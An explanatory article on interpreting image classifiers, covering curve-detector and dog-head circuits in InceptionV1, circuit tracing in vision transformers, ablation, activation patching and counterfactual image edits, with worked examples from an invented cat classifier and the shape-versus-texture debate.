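ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) is 1 whether x is 1 or -1. Without ReLU, the formula becomes x + (-x), which is always 0, so fine texture seems to have no effect. Voss and colleagues found this problem in a real boundary detector, neuron 345 in layer 3b. A texture neuron two layers back strongly affected the detectors feeding into neuron 345, but the expanded weights from the texture neuron to neuron 345 largely cancelled out.

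A researcher can avoid the cancellation by measuring the influence for one picture, where each ReLU is either on or off. This method doesn't always find the same connections as reading the weights directly. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares the two for a language-model unit that responds to the word "all". Two strong connections from earlier layers appeared both in the weights and in the calculation for a particular sentence, but the calculation also included connections that depended on the preceding words.

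### The curve detectors

Researchers have studied no part of InceptionV1's weights more thoroughly than those around a family of ten neurons in layer 3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at its own angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves, four of which don't use the weights between neurons:

- Pictures optimised to activate the neurons reliably contain curves.
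- Photographs that activate them strongly contain curves at the expected angle, while those that activate them moderately tend to contain flatter or misaligned curves.
- Drawn curves activate them at the expected angle, but straight lines and sharp corners don't activate them strongly.
- When someone rotates a picture that activates one detector, its activation gradually falls and the detector for the next angle takes over.

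In later experiments, drawn curves raised the activation of one detector, 3b:379, to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the activations. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation. Many of the other patches contained faint curves that the researcher had missed, so the true share is probably higher, but nobody has shown that it is close to 100%.

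Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so they could also have suggested that it detects clocks. The weights are most useful in cases like this. The curve detectors receive most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one at the same angle form a 5-by-5 grid. Large positive weights trace the shape of the curve across the grid, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The weights from an early detector for the opposite angle are negative along the same path. The later neuron therefore responds most when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one, and nothing in the large weights requires clock hands or numerals.

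The same pattern recurs, rotated, for the other angles. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traces the neurons back to the first layer and reports that simple edge filters combine into rough line detectors, these into lines and early curves, and those into the final curve detectors. Because most steps consist of rotated copies of the same few patterns, a reader has about fifty times less to understand than if each weight had to be studied separately.

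Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, tested whether this symmetry was more than a way of arranging the pictures. They trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor, because they had made no effort to tune it, but it still developed curve detectors and several other families found in InceptionV1. The result supports the idea that rotated copies are a natural way to build these detectors. (The four curve detectors they used to display the weights were chosen for their clarity, so other parts of the family look messier.)

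The curve detectors feed into later neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces, and the weights place each piece of curve where it belongs in the larger shape. These connections fit the description of the neurons as curve detectors, since a clock detector, for example, would be an odd input to a neuron for spirals.

For the last argument, the researchers built curve detectors themselves. They wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to their understanding of the algorithm, without copying the original weights. Olah reported that the work spanned hundreds of neurons over five layers. The resulting network has about 50,000 weights. On drawn curves with a range of angles and radii, the hand-built neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

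This is the strongest evidence of the seven, because a vague or incomplete explanation would not have been enough to choose the weights. It also meets Lillicrap and Kording's demand for a description that engineers can build from, although only for a curve detector, not a whole image recogniser. The copy handles changes in colour and texture less well than the original, so the explanation accounts better for how InceptionV1 detects the shape of a curve than for how it ignores everything else. The seven arguments also don't rule out that other things occasionally activate the neurons. Olah and colleagues concluded only that any such cases must be rare or cause weaker activations.

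### From curves to a dog's head

A cat's ear is a much more complex feature than a curve. The closest detailed example in the early work on InceptionV1 is a four-layer circuit for detecting dogs' heads. The network has to distinguish more than a hundred kinds of dog, so it has many neurons for detecting parts of dogs.

The circuit handles left-facing and right-facing heads in two mirrored paths that span three layers. At each step, each path has negative weights to the other. The weights are specific enough that neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. Both paths then feed into neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

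In a much simplified version, let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

```
left = max(0, l - r)      right = max(0, r - l)      head = left + right
```

A head facing either way gives 1, but equally strong evidence for both directions gives 0. The weights show that this network does something more organised than respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, although that cruder method could have produced a similar result. The weights also shift the areas for the two directions so that the snouts end up in the same place. The formula has the same form as the boundary detector's, so expanded weights that skipped the middle layer would cancel here too. Olah and colleagues noted that in the real network, information about parts of heads also reaches the later neurons by more direct routes.

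In 2020 they mainly showed the pattern of the weights. They planned to return to the circuit in a later article and test their explanation by editing its weights. None of the later articles in their series was about this circuit, but Olah gave one result in a 2020 talk. Removing the neuron for right-facing heads with necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. The explanation predicts this result, which would be hard to explain if the network combined parts in any order. Olah gave no figures, so it is unclear how many animals were misclassified or whether any of them faced left.

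The explanation of the circuit also depends on how the neurons its weights connect are described. Cammarata has since argued that some of InceptionV1's "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera. If that applies to any neurons in this circuit, the account of what the weights compute has to change, even though the weights are the same.

### What an account of cats' ears would need

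A similar account of cats' ears would begin with the earlier units that feed into the ear unit, probably including ones that detect sloping edges and fur. It would have to give the positions of these features, because two slopes make an ear only if they meet at the top. It would also have to include the large negative weights, such as one from a unit that detects long snouts.

Ears look different from different directions, so the account should cover whether the network has separate units for the left and right ears, or for heads turned to either side, and where it combines them. A classifier that only decides between cat and not-cat may be less likely than InceptionV1 to develop such an elaborate arrangement. The account would then trace the ear unit's connections forwards to the cat score and include at least one prediction that could fail, such as which photographs the classifier would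 get wrong if a particular connection were removed. Setting the weights by hand would be a further test, though it's hard to list all the earlier units involved in detecting something as complex as fur.

Related published work provides parts of such an account. The few dimensions that represent a rabbit in the example from The Cognitive Revolution suggest what the units might look like, but the example doesn't trace the weights that compute them. Researchers increasingly automate this tracing. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) starts from one picture and repeatedly links neurons that affect each other and respond to related things. For one picture in ResNet-50, this produced 20 separate circuits, each for a particular visual concept. *EXP-CAM* (2025) cites an earlier automated method by Rajaram and colleagues, who showed that editing the circuits they found could change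 a network's predictions.

Researchers can also use automated searches to compare classes. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that in a vision transformer, the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared more connections with each other than with the circuits for a revolver or a fish. A circuit for cats would therefore probably share many connections with circuits for other animals. But separate runs of the search for the same class found circuits that shared only a core of connections, so a connection in one published diagram may be missing from another.

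### Circuits in vision transformers

Vision transformers are harder to read than convolutional networks. They divide a picture into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. The layers also move information between patches through a process called attention, in amounts that depend on the picture. Unlike InceptionV1, vision transformers have no fixed grid of weights from an earlier unit to a later one.

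*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a way around this. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer of three transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on class labels. These autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest entries instead of penalising every active one. The researchers then described 200 entries per layer by hand, about 6,600 across the three models.

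The early entries mostly responded to simple things such as colours and lines, and the later ones to objects and their parts. One entry in the middle of the network responded to the foreheads of many different animals. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found these entries easier to interpret than "neurons". This may be consistent with Cammarata, because the "neurons" compared here appear to be single numbers in the residual stream. No ReLU acts on these numbers separately, so there is less reason to expect each of them to have its own meaning.

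To find a circuit, the method estimates how much an earlier entry u affects the score for a class through a later entry d:

```
importance = (effect of d on score) × (effect of u on d) × (u - median of u)
```

Suppose u is 2.0 in this picture and its median is 0.5, a difference of 1.5. If raising u by 1 would raise d by 0.4, and raising d by 1 would raise the score by 3, the importance is 3 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.8. The method picks the most important entries in the last layer, then the entries in the previous layer that affect them most, and so on back to the start.

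The researchers tested the circuits on 1,500 photographs. They kept the chosen entries, set the rest to their medians, and measured how much of the class score remained. If the score is 10 for the full model, 2 with everything at its median and 8 with the circuit, the circuit keeps (8 - 2) / (10 - 2), or 75%. The average results were:

| Model | Random entries | Chosen neurons | Chosen entries |
|---|---|---|---|
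| Trained on class labels | 30.2% | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 27.5% | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 27.0% | 32.4% | 82.3% |

These are good results, but they are averages over circuits of many sizes. The 94.1% doesn't apply to the diagrams people read, which contain only three entries per layer. A circuit can also include an "error" entry, which has no description and stands for whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. A test of the steps inside the circuits gave a more modest result. In the model trained on class labels, removing the chosen entries from one layer reduced the activations of the chosen entries in later layers by an average of 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. Much of what activates the later entries therefore seems to come from outside the circuit.

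One diagram shows how the model recognises a Granny Smith apple. Entries for green dominate the first six layers, followed by entries for round shapes, then round fruits, and finally one that responds only to Granny Smiths. The sequence is plausible and the researchers had expected something like it, which is a reason to test it carefully. The diagram doesn't show whether the last entry needs both green and round or whether a lot of one can make up for a lack of the other.

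Another, more surprising diagram showed that the model recognised a freight car by its wheels, its container and the graffiti on it. Switching off the graffiti entry made the model better at distinguishing real freight cars from pictures that only contained graffiti, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. A similar diagram might show that a cat classifier relies on sofas.

The method also traced an entry for curves back through simpler curves and lines to contrasts in colour, much as in InceptionV1. Finding the same sequence in such a different kind of network is some evidence that the curve circuit is not peculiar to one model.

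Compared with reading weights directly, the method loses two kinds of information. It averages each entry over all the patches, so it can't show that one slope has to be to the left of another, although some entries respond to particular positions. It also gives zero importance to any entry at its median. If a "long snout" entry is usually inactive and the picture has no snout, the diagram will omit that entry, even if a snout would have greatly lowered the cat score. Each diagram explains only one picture. The researchers found that pictures of the same class shared more entries in the later layers than in the earlier ones, and they warned that the network may reach the right answer by different paths for two pictures of the same class.

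### The weights left out

Every circuit described here leaves out most of the network's weights. Researchers usually start with the largest weights and stop when there are too many smaller ones to examine. Voss and colleagues admitted they didn't know how much of the explanation was in the small weights, and thought polysemantic neurons might be a sign of something important there.

Many small weights can have a large combined effect if their contributions don't cancel. Suppose a unit has 10 weights of 0.5 and 6,000 weights of 0.01 or -0.01, and all its input activations are 1. The large weights contribute 5. If the small ones have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 0.01 × √6,000, or 0.8. If they are all positive, they contribute 60. A list of the largest weights would be the same in both cases.

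The hand-built curve detectors are the best reply to this objection. They leave out the small weights that the researchers didn't understand and still reproduce the main behaviour, so those weights can't be essential to it. But the hand-built detectors have trouble with colours and textures, which suggests that some of the omitted connections are useful. The simple explanation also doesn't predict that barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift the trained detectors' activations by several standard deviations.

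Networks trained to have few connections would avoid much of the problem, but Voss and colleagues considered it speculative to apply conclusions from such networks to ordinary ones. Tigges and colleagues found that a language model does nearly as well with only its strongest neurons. This is encouraging, but they chose the strongest neurons separately for each piece of text, so a connection that is negligible for one text may be important for another.

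A circuit can therefore work on every picture in a test and fail on one that is almost identical. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives examples from networks that recognise traffic signs. Circuits chosen by testing on sample pictures sometimes failed when the input changed very slightly. Another method found circuits of similar size with a mathematical guarantee that they would work for all changes up to a fixed, very small limit. The examples were chosen to illustrate this contrast, so they don't show how often ordinary circuits fail. The guarantee also covers only very small changes to the pictures used, and a new photograph of a cat would differ from earlier ones by much more.

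## Testing whether the cat score depends on the units

Even a complete account of how the network computes unit E would not show that the cat score depends on it. Suppose E's weight in the last layer of the invented classifier were 0 instead of 2.0. E would respond to the same pictures, and "pointed ears" would describe it just as well, but changing E would not affect the score.

Training can produce such a unit if it helps with something else, such as telling breeds of dog apart. The classes that depend on a unit may also have little to do with its description. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that removing a network's units for faces reduced accuracy most for several breeds of dog and for objects that appear with people, such as seat belts. An ear unit could also raise the scores for "cat" and "fox" equally, so the cat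 score would depend on it but the choice between cat and fox would not.

### Four tests on one photograph

The simplest test is a unit's contribution, its weight times its activation, which is 2.0 for E in the example photograph.

The other tests change the unit's activation and recompute the score. Ablation sets the activation to a fixed value, usually zero or the unit's average over a collection of pictures. Activation swapping, which researchers usually call activation patching, replaces it with the unit's activation on another picture. In the table, the other picture shows a cat with folded ears, for which E is 0.2.

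| Change to the example photograph's activations | Cat score | Probability of a cat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0.786 |
| E set to zero | -0.7 | 0.332 |
| E set to an average of 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| E swapped for 0.2 | -0.3 | 0.426 |
| C set to zero | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| E and C set to zero | -1.9 | 0.130 |
| Everything except E and C set to zero | 0.2 | 0.550 |

The classifier no longer labels the photograph a cat when E is set to zero, but it still does when E is set to its average. Both results are correct. Setting E to zero tests what would happen if the classifier found no sign of pointed ears, and using the average measures how much this photograph's ears add compared with a typical picture. The average also depends on the collection, and 0.5 is plausible if about half the pictures show cats. In the invented collection of 10,000 photographs, E fires on only 6%, so its average might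 be 0.06, which gives a score of -0.58. A report that "removing" a unit changed the decision is therefore incomplete without the replacement value.

An average can also be a value the unit almost never has. Suppose E is 0 for half of all pictures and 1 for the rest, and a later neuron computes max(0, E - 0.6). That neuron's activation averages 0.2 if a researcher swaps in E from random pictures, but it is always 0 if the researcher sets E to its average, 0.5.

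Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, writes that researchers generally don't consider zero a principled replacement value unless it is the unit's default, as it is for the entries of a sparse autoencoder. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero too aggressive in language models, because using it meant keeping more of the network to preserve performance. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes a constant found by optimisation. For a claim about ears, the most informative replacement value comes from a picture that differs only in the ears, but such pictures are hard to find.

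The table also shows why researchers usually measure effects on scores. Removing E costs 2.0 points, removing C costs 1.2, and removing both costs 3.2, which is the sum. The probability falls by 0.454 without E and by 0.261 without C. These add up to 0.715, but removing both lowers it by only 0.656. The difference can be much larger for confident decisions. If the score were 8, losing the same 2.0 points would only lower the probability from 0.9997 to 0.9975. (Effects on scores add up exactly here because the last layer is a weighted sum. They need not do so when there are ReLUs in between.)

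### Needed and enough

Removing a unit tests whether the decision needs it, and removing all the other units tests whether it is enough on its own. If a score above 0 counts as a cat and removed units are set to zero, the cat decision for this photograph needs E. But E is not enough, because on its own it gives a score of 2.0 - 3.0 = -1.0. The decision doesn't need C, since the score without it is still 0.1.

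E and C together are enough, with a score of 0.2. E, the whiskers and the sofa, the units left when C is removed, are also enough. More than one set of units can therefore be enough, so a researcher who finds one such set should not conclude that the classifier ignores the other units.

Kelly and Chockler (2025) applied the same distinction to pixels in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. They used three classifiers (ResNet-50, MobileNet and Swin-T) and three collections of pictures, including about 4,000 photographs from ImageNet. Their program ranks a picture's pixels by their influence on the decision. It adds them in that order to a blank picture and deletes them from the original, until the added pixels produce the original class and the picture without them does not. It then adds more pixels until the classifier's confidence also matches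 its confidence on the original picture.

On average, about 4% of the pixels were enough to produce the original class, but it took about 53% to match the confidence as well. A set that is enough to produce the right class can therefore leave out much of what determined the score. The same is true of E and C, which produce the right class with a score of 0.2 instead of 1.3.

Adding information can also reverse a decision. In one photograph of a ladybird, a small set of pixels was enough for a classifier to answer "ladybird", but adding no more than 20 others changed the answer to "newt". Given the whole photograph, it answered "ladybird" again. This can't happen in the invented classifier, because none of its units lowers the score. Suppose it also had a long-snout unit with a weight of -1.0 and an activation of 0.4. E and C would still be enough on their own, but adding the snout would lower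 their score to -0.2, and then adding the whiskers and the sofa would raise it to 0.9.

These sets of pixels are approximate, because finding exact ones is computationally intractable, as Kelly and Chockler proved. Each set applies to only one photograph, with the missing pixels set to zero, and doesn't show which units inside the network use its pixels.

### Removing units from real classifiers

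Early ablation studies seemed to disagree about whether single units matter. DeepMind's 2018 deletion experiments suggested that easily interpretable neurons were no more important than confusing ones. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reported that removing neurons that respond mainly to one class harmed a trained ResNet-50 less than removing random ones.

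Part of the disagreement came from measuring accuracy over all classes. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes, and removing one unit lowers accuracy on only one of them, by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by just 0.05 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) also measured accuracy on each class separately. According to *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), this earlier work showed that a few units dominate the accuracy of particular classes.

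Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested both needed and enough on a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. For "ski resort", the four most important of the 512 units in one layer detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would give 50%:

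| Units in the layer | Ski resort accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| Without the top 4 | 64.0% |
| Without the top 20 | 53.5% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% |

The network needed the 20 units to recognise ski resorts, and they were nearly enough on their own. Removing them hardly affected the other scenes, since accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. However, 20 units are too many to describe in a short sentence about how the network recognises ski resorts.

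*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a more recent study of a small classifier, also found that groups of units matter. It used pictures that the network had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Setting the eight most relevant neurons for each class to zero lowered accuracy to 61.7%, while removing random neurons lowered it by only 3.6 points.

Single units can matter very little even when they seem closely tied to a class. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a convolutional classifier to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, with 92.2% accuracy, and then trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 entries on the classifier's final features. Sharma chose eight entries that seemed to respond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts of biplanes. For each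 entry, Sharma took the 50 picture patches that activated it most, set the entry to zero everywhere in the picture, and measured the score for the correct class. Sharma compared this score with the one from rebuilt activations in which no entry had been set to zero, so that errors in rebuilding would not be mistaken for the entry's effect.

Removing one entry lowered the score by 0.098 on average and changed no predictions. One entry had responded to landing gear, and its 50 strongest patches all came from Boeing 737s, but removing it lowered the score by only 0.073. Blurring the matching part of the picture lowered the score by 4.5 on average and changed 22% of predictions. Sharma attributes this difference to the classifier spreading its evidence over many entries and positions. The blur removes everything in that part of the picture, while the ablation removes one entry.

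As a control, Sharma removed random entries, which had almost no effect. This control is weak because a random entry in a sparse autoencoder is probably already inactive. Eight hand-picked entries also can't show how often single entries matter.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, got a very different result with a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten classes, including churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. Suppressing the main entry for churches reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. This classifier had an easier task, and one entry tended to dominate each class. Flovik's intervention was also broader, because it reduced the last-layer weights of every neuron that the entry used and so suppressed anything else those neurons carried. The description of an ear unit wouldn't show whether it matters as much as the church entry or as little as the landing gear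 one.

### Other units that carry the same information

A small effect can also mean that another unit compensates for the removed one. Suppose the invented classifier had a second ear unit, D, and used F = min(1, E + D) in place of E. (A network can compute this with ReLU as E + D - max(0, E + D - 1).) If E and D are both 1.0, F is 1 and the score is still 1.3. Removing either one alone leaves F at 1, so the score doesn't change. Someone who tested one unit at a time would conclude that ears don't matter, but removing both lowers the score to -0.7.

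Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Mueller argues that standard ablations systematically miss such causes. Flovik's classifier may contain an example. Suppressing an entry for towers lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are shaped like columns, but hardly changed accuracy on churches. Flovik suggests that the classifier can still recognise churches by other features, such as steeples and stained glass.

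*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measured redundancy in models that answer questions about pictures. It examined attention heads, which move information between positions, and focused on those that pushed the models towards prior knowledge and away from what the picture showed. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of these cases removing any single head left the answer unchanged. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3%, so redundancy can vary a great deal between networks. Removing a single head still reduced the original answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so measuring scores can reveal partial redundancy that counting changed answers would miss. Measuring scores would not help with E and D, because removing either unit alone has no effect on the score.

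Researchers usually check for backup units by removing units in groups, but there are far too many groups to try them all. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million groups of three. Researchers have to choose which groups to test, perhaps by picking units with similar descriptions. Bau and colleagues ranked units by the damage from removing each one alone. This would put perfect duplicates at the bottom, because removing one leaves the other to do the same job. Their results still rule out a complete backup for the top 20 ski-resort units, because the network did little better than guessing at ski resorts with the remaining 492.

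Ablation also can't show what the network would have learned without the unit. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that the rest of the network was trained with the unit in place. In earlier experiments, its authors discouraged neurons from specialising in one class during training and found that networks didn't need such neurons. So a cat classifier may depend on its ear unit even though another classifier could do equally well without one.

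### Activations the network never meets in normal use

Ablation can also make a unit seem more important than it is. Suppose E and D never differ by more than 0.1 for any photograph, and another neuron computes

```
H = max(0, D - E - 0.1)
```

H is then 0 for every photograph. If a researcher sets E to 0 and leaves D at 1.0, H becomes 0.9. Because H has a weight of -1.0, the cat score falls from 1.3 to 0.4, although D fully makes up for the loss of E in F. The whole drop comes from H, which plays no part in normal decisions. Setting E to its average of 0.5 only reduces the problem, because H is still 0.4. Both 0.5 and 1.0 are ordinary values, but E and D never have them at the same time.

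Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that this problem is general. Repeatedly swapping single activations between ordinary examples will eventually produce a combination that never occurs naturally, unless every value of one activation can occur with every value of the others. They also found that three common methods, including rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, produced unnatural activations in language models.

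Such changes are harmless if the later layers ignore them, but they can also falsely confirm a claim. Grant and colleagues built a small network by hand and tested an intervention meant to turn examples of class B into class A. It worked for both kinds of example, but for one kind only by activating a neuron that had been inactive for every natural example. A researcher who checked only the final answer would have counted this as a success.

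A common remedy is to choose replacement values from the normal range. For this reason, *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) replaces an object's activations with the average over all patches of the same picture. Grant and colleagues trained an intervention to produce more natural activations. In an artificial task, this reduced the distance to natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the intervention still succeeded more than 99% of the time. They caution that a smaller distance only reduces the risk, and recommend reporting the distance and repeating the test in different contexts. Checking which neurons become active only after the change would also help, and would reveal H in the example above.

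### Effects through several layers

A unit several layers before the cat score can affect it by more than one route, and the effects can cancel. Suppose an early edge detector raises E enough to add 0.6 to the score, but also activates a fox unit that subtracts 0.6. Removing the edge detector doesn't change the score, even though E depends on the edge detector and the score depends on E.

Mueller gives the example of a hiker who ducks to avoid a rolling boulder. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. So even when each event in a chain depends on the one before it, the last may not depend on the first.

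One remedy is to measure the effect on the unit in between. Mueller did this for a language-model unit that helps continue sequences of numbers. Researchers had earlier built a circuit using only components that affected the final answer, so it did not explain the unit's inputs. When Mueller measured effects on the unit's activation, the new circuit showed detectors for particular numbers feeding into detectors for lists of numbers. Mueller also found a unit for numbers in bracketed citations. But this approach can add many connections, including some that barely affect the answer.

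Another remedy is to change the edge detector while holding the fox unit at its original activation. The score then falls by 0.6, which is the effect through E. However, the edge detector and the fox unit may now have values that never occur together.

### Contribution decomposition

A unit far from the score has no single weight to multiply by its activation. A common substitute is the slope, which is the change in the score divided by a very small change in the activation. With two duplicate ear units, the slope fails in the same way as ablation, because a small change in E leaves F at 1.

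The integrated gradients method averages the slope as activations rise from a baseline to their real values. If E and D rise together from 0 to 1, F increases until both reach 0.5 and then stays at 1. The slope of F with respect to each unit therefore averages 0.5. Since F has a weight of 2.0, each unit contributes 1.0 to the cat score, and together they account for all 2.0 points that come from the ears.

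In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used this method on ResNet-50. For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they calculated how much every neuron in selected layers contributed to the winning class's score. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions instead of the activations, so that its entries represented groups of neurons that tend to raise scores together.

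In every layer studied, contributions were concentrated in fewer neurons than activity was. Some very active neurons lowered the winning score. A list of the most active neurons for a picture of a cat may therefore include many that don't matter to the "cat" score and some that lower it.

Melander and colleagues tested the groups by removing the chosen neurons and, separately, by keeping only those neurons. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the neurons greatly reduced accuracy on these spiders and hardly affected other classes. Keeping only the chosen neurons left a network that could accurately recognise only black widows. In tests across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, fewer neurons had to be removed to disable a class when the groups were based on contributions than when they were based on activations.

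The groups include only positive contributions, so they would leave out a snout unit that lowers the cat score. The researchers mostly explained the winning class's score, which can make a unit look important even if it raises the cat and fox scores equally. They also contrasted classes and found that a similarly small share of neurons mattered.

The method was less effective on a vision transformer. Removing an entire attention layer, or the layer of neurons that follows it, reduced performance by only about 10%, because the residual stream still carried the results of earlier layers to later ones. In the deeper half of the network, removing the groups that were most active for a class reduced performance on other classes more than on that class.

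## Testing the claim by editing the picture

Ablation requires access to a classifier's activations, but anyone who can run the classifier can change the ears or the coat in a photograph and see how the cat score changes. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, illustrates the logic with a well-known experiment on hiring. Researchers gave university staff applications for a job as a laboratory manager that were identical except for the applicant's name, which was either "John" or "Jennifer". The staff favoured John, and since nothing else differed, the name must have been the cause. A picture edited to test the effect of one feature in this way is called a counterfactual.

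The table shows how some edits to the example photograph affect the invented classifier, whose cat score is 2.0E + 1.5C + 1.0W + 1.0S - 3.0. Someone who couldn't inspect the classifier's internals would see only the last two columns.

| Edit | E | C | W | S | Cat score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 | |
| Grey patches over both ears | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | -0.5 | -1.8 |
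| Patches of the same size over the flank | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | -0.3 |
| Ears folded down | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | -0.3 | -1.6 |
| Coat turned blue, stripes kept | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.15 | -0.15 |
| Stripes removed, colour kept | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | -1.2 |
| Sofa replaced with a lawn | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | -0.6 |

Covering the ears with grey patches lowers the score by 1.8 points, but grey patches anywhere might lower it. Patches on the flank, used as a control, lower it by 0.3 points, so roughly 1.5 of the 1.8 points come from the ears in particular. The control isn't perfect, because the flank has stripes that also matter, and a careful researcher would try patches in many places. Folding the ears instead tests them without using patches.

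"Coloration" could mean the coat's stripes or its colour, and the two edits to the coat show that this classifier depends heavily on the stripes and hardly at all on the colour. Replacing the sofa with a lawn shows that the sofa matters too. In a real classifier, though, the lawn might itself count as evidence, perhaps for "dog", so several backgrounds are worth trying.

Unlike ablating a single unit, editing the ears in the picture affects every unit that responds to them, including any backups. However, the edit doesn't identify the units responsible.

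### What a heat map shows

A heat map colours each part of a photograph by how much it matters to the cat score. One method slides a small grey square across the photograph and records how far the cat score falls at each position. Other methods, such as Grad-CAM, use the network's activations. Grad-CAM takes the grids of activations from a late layer, multiplies each grid by the average slope of the cat score with respect to its activations, adds the grids together and sets negative totals to zero.

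If the ears light up, the evidence is probably there, but the map doesn't show what kind of evidence it is. Consider three invented classifiers that each take 2.0 points of their cat score from the ears. One uses the outline, one the texture of the fur and one the colour. The table gives the points that each loses after four edits:

| The classifier uses | Grey square over the ears | Ears rounded off | Fur smoothed | Ears tinted green |
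|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur texture | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Colour | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

A heat map made with grey squares contains only the first column, which is the same for all three. The other edits distinguish them. *Explaining in Style* (2021), a paper from Google on generating such edits, makes the same criticism. Heat maps can show which areas to change to affect a decision, but not how to change them, and they are poorly suited to properties such as size and colour that don't belong to one place. (Some kinds of heat map also hardly change when researchers randomise the network's weights.)

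Shukla's method CAVLI makes heat maps more specific by comparing two of them. One marks the regions most associated with a concept such as "grassland", which the user defines with example pictures. The other marks the regions most involved in a decision such as "cow". Their overlap measures how much the decision depends on the concept, which helps detect when a network relies on the background. For ears, a large overlap would still not show whether the network uses their outline, fur or colour.

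### A cat with elephant skin

Researchers have argued for years about which of these properties image classifiers rely on. They usually assumed that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another.

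They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. Their best-known example combines a tabby cat with a close-up of elephant skin. A person sees a cat with strange skin. ResNet-50 classified both original pictures correctly, but it classified the combination as an Indian elephant.

The full experiment covered 16 categories, including cats, bears, cars and clocks. Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, all of which four standard networks classified correctly, and made 1,280 combinations. Ten people saw each combination for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks classified the same pictures. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the shares were:

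| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

InceptionV1 contains the curve detectors and the circuit for dogs' heads, so it can detect shapes. The experiment suggests that when shape and texture indicate different classes, texture often determines the classification.

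The preference also depends on training. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so texture no longer helped identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the originals. An account of how one cat classifier works may therefore be wrong for another with the same design.

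### Removing one kind of information at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute both the method and the conclusion. They point out that the repainted pictures carried over colour and pieces of outline along with the texture. The texture also covered the background, so the networks got evidence of the texture from the whole picture but evidence of the shape from only part of it. People clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

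Their more basic objection is that a network that follows texture when texture and shape conflict may not need texture in an ordinary picture. Suppose a network gets 4 points of evidence from texture and 3 from shape, and needs 2.5 to recognise a cat. It will follow texture when the two conflict, but in an ordinary photograph either one alone is enough.

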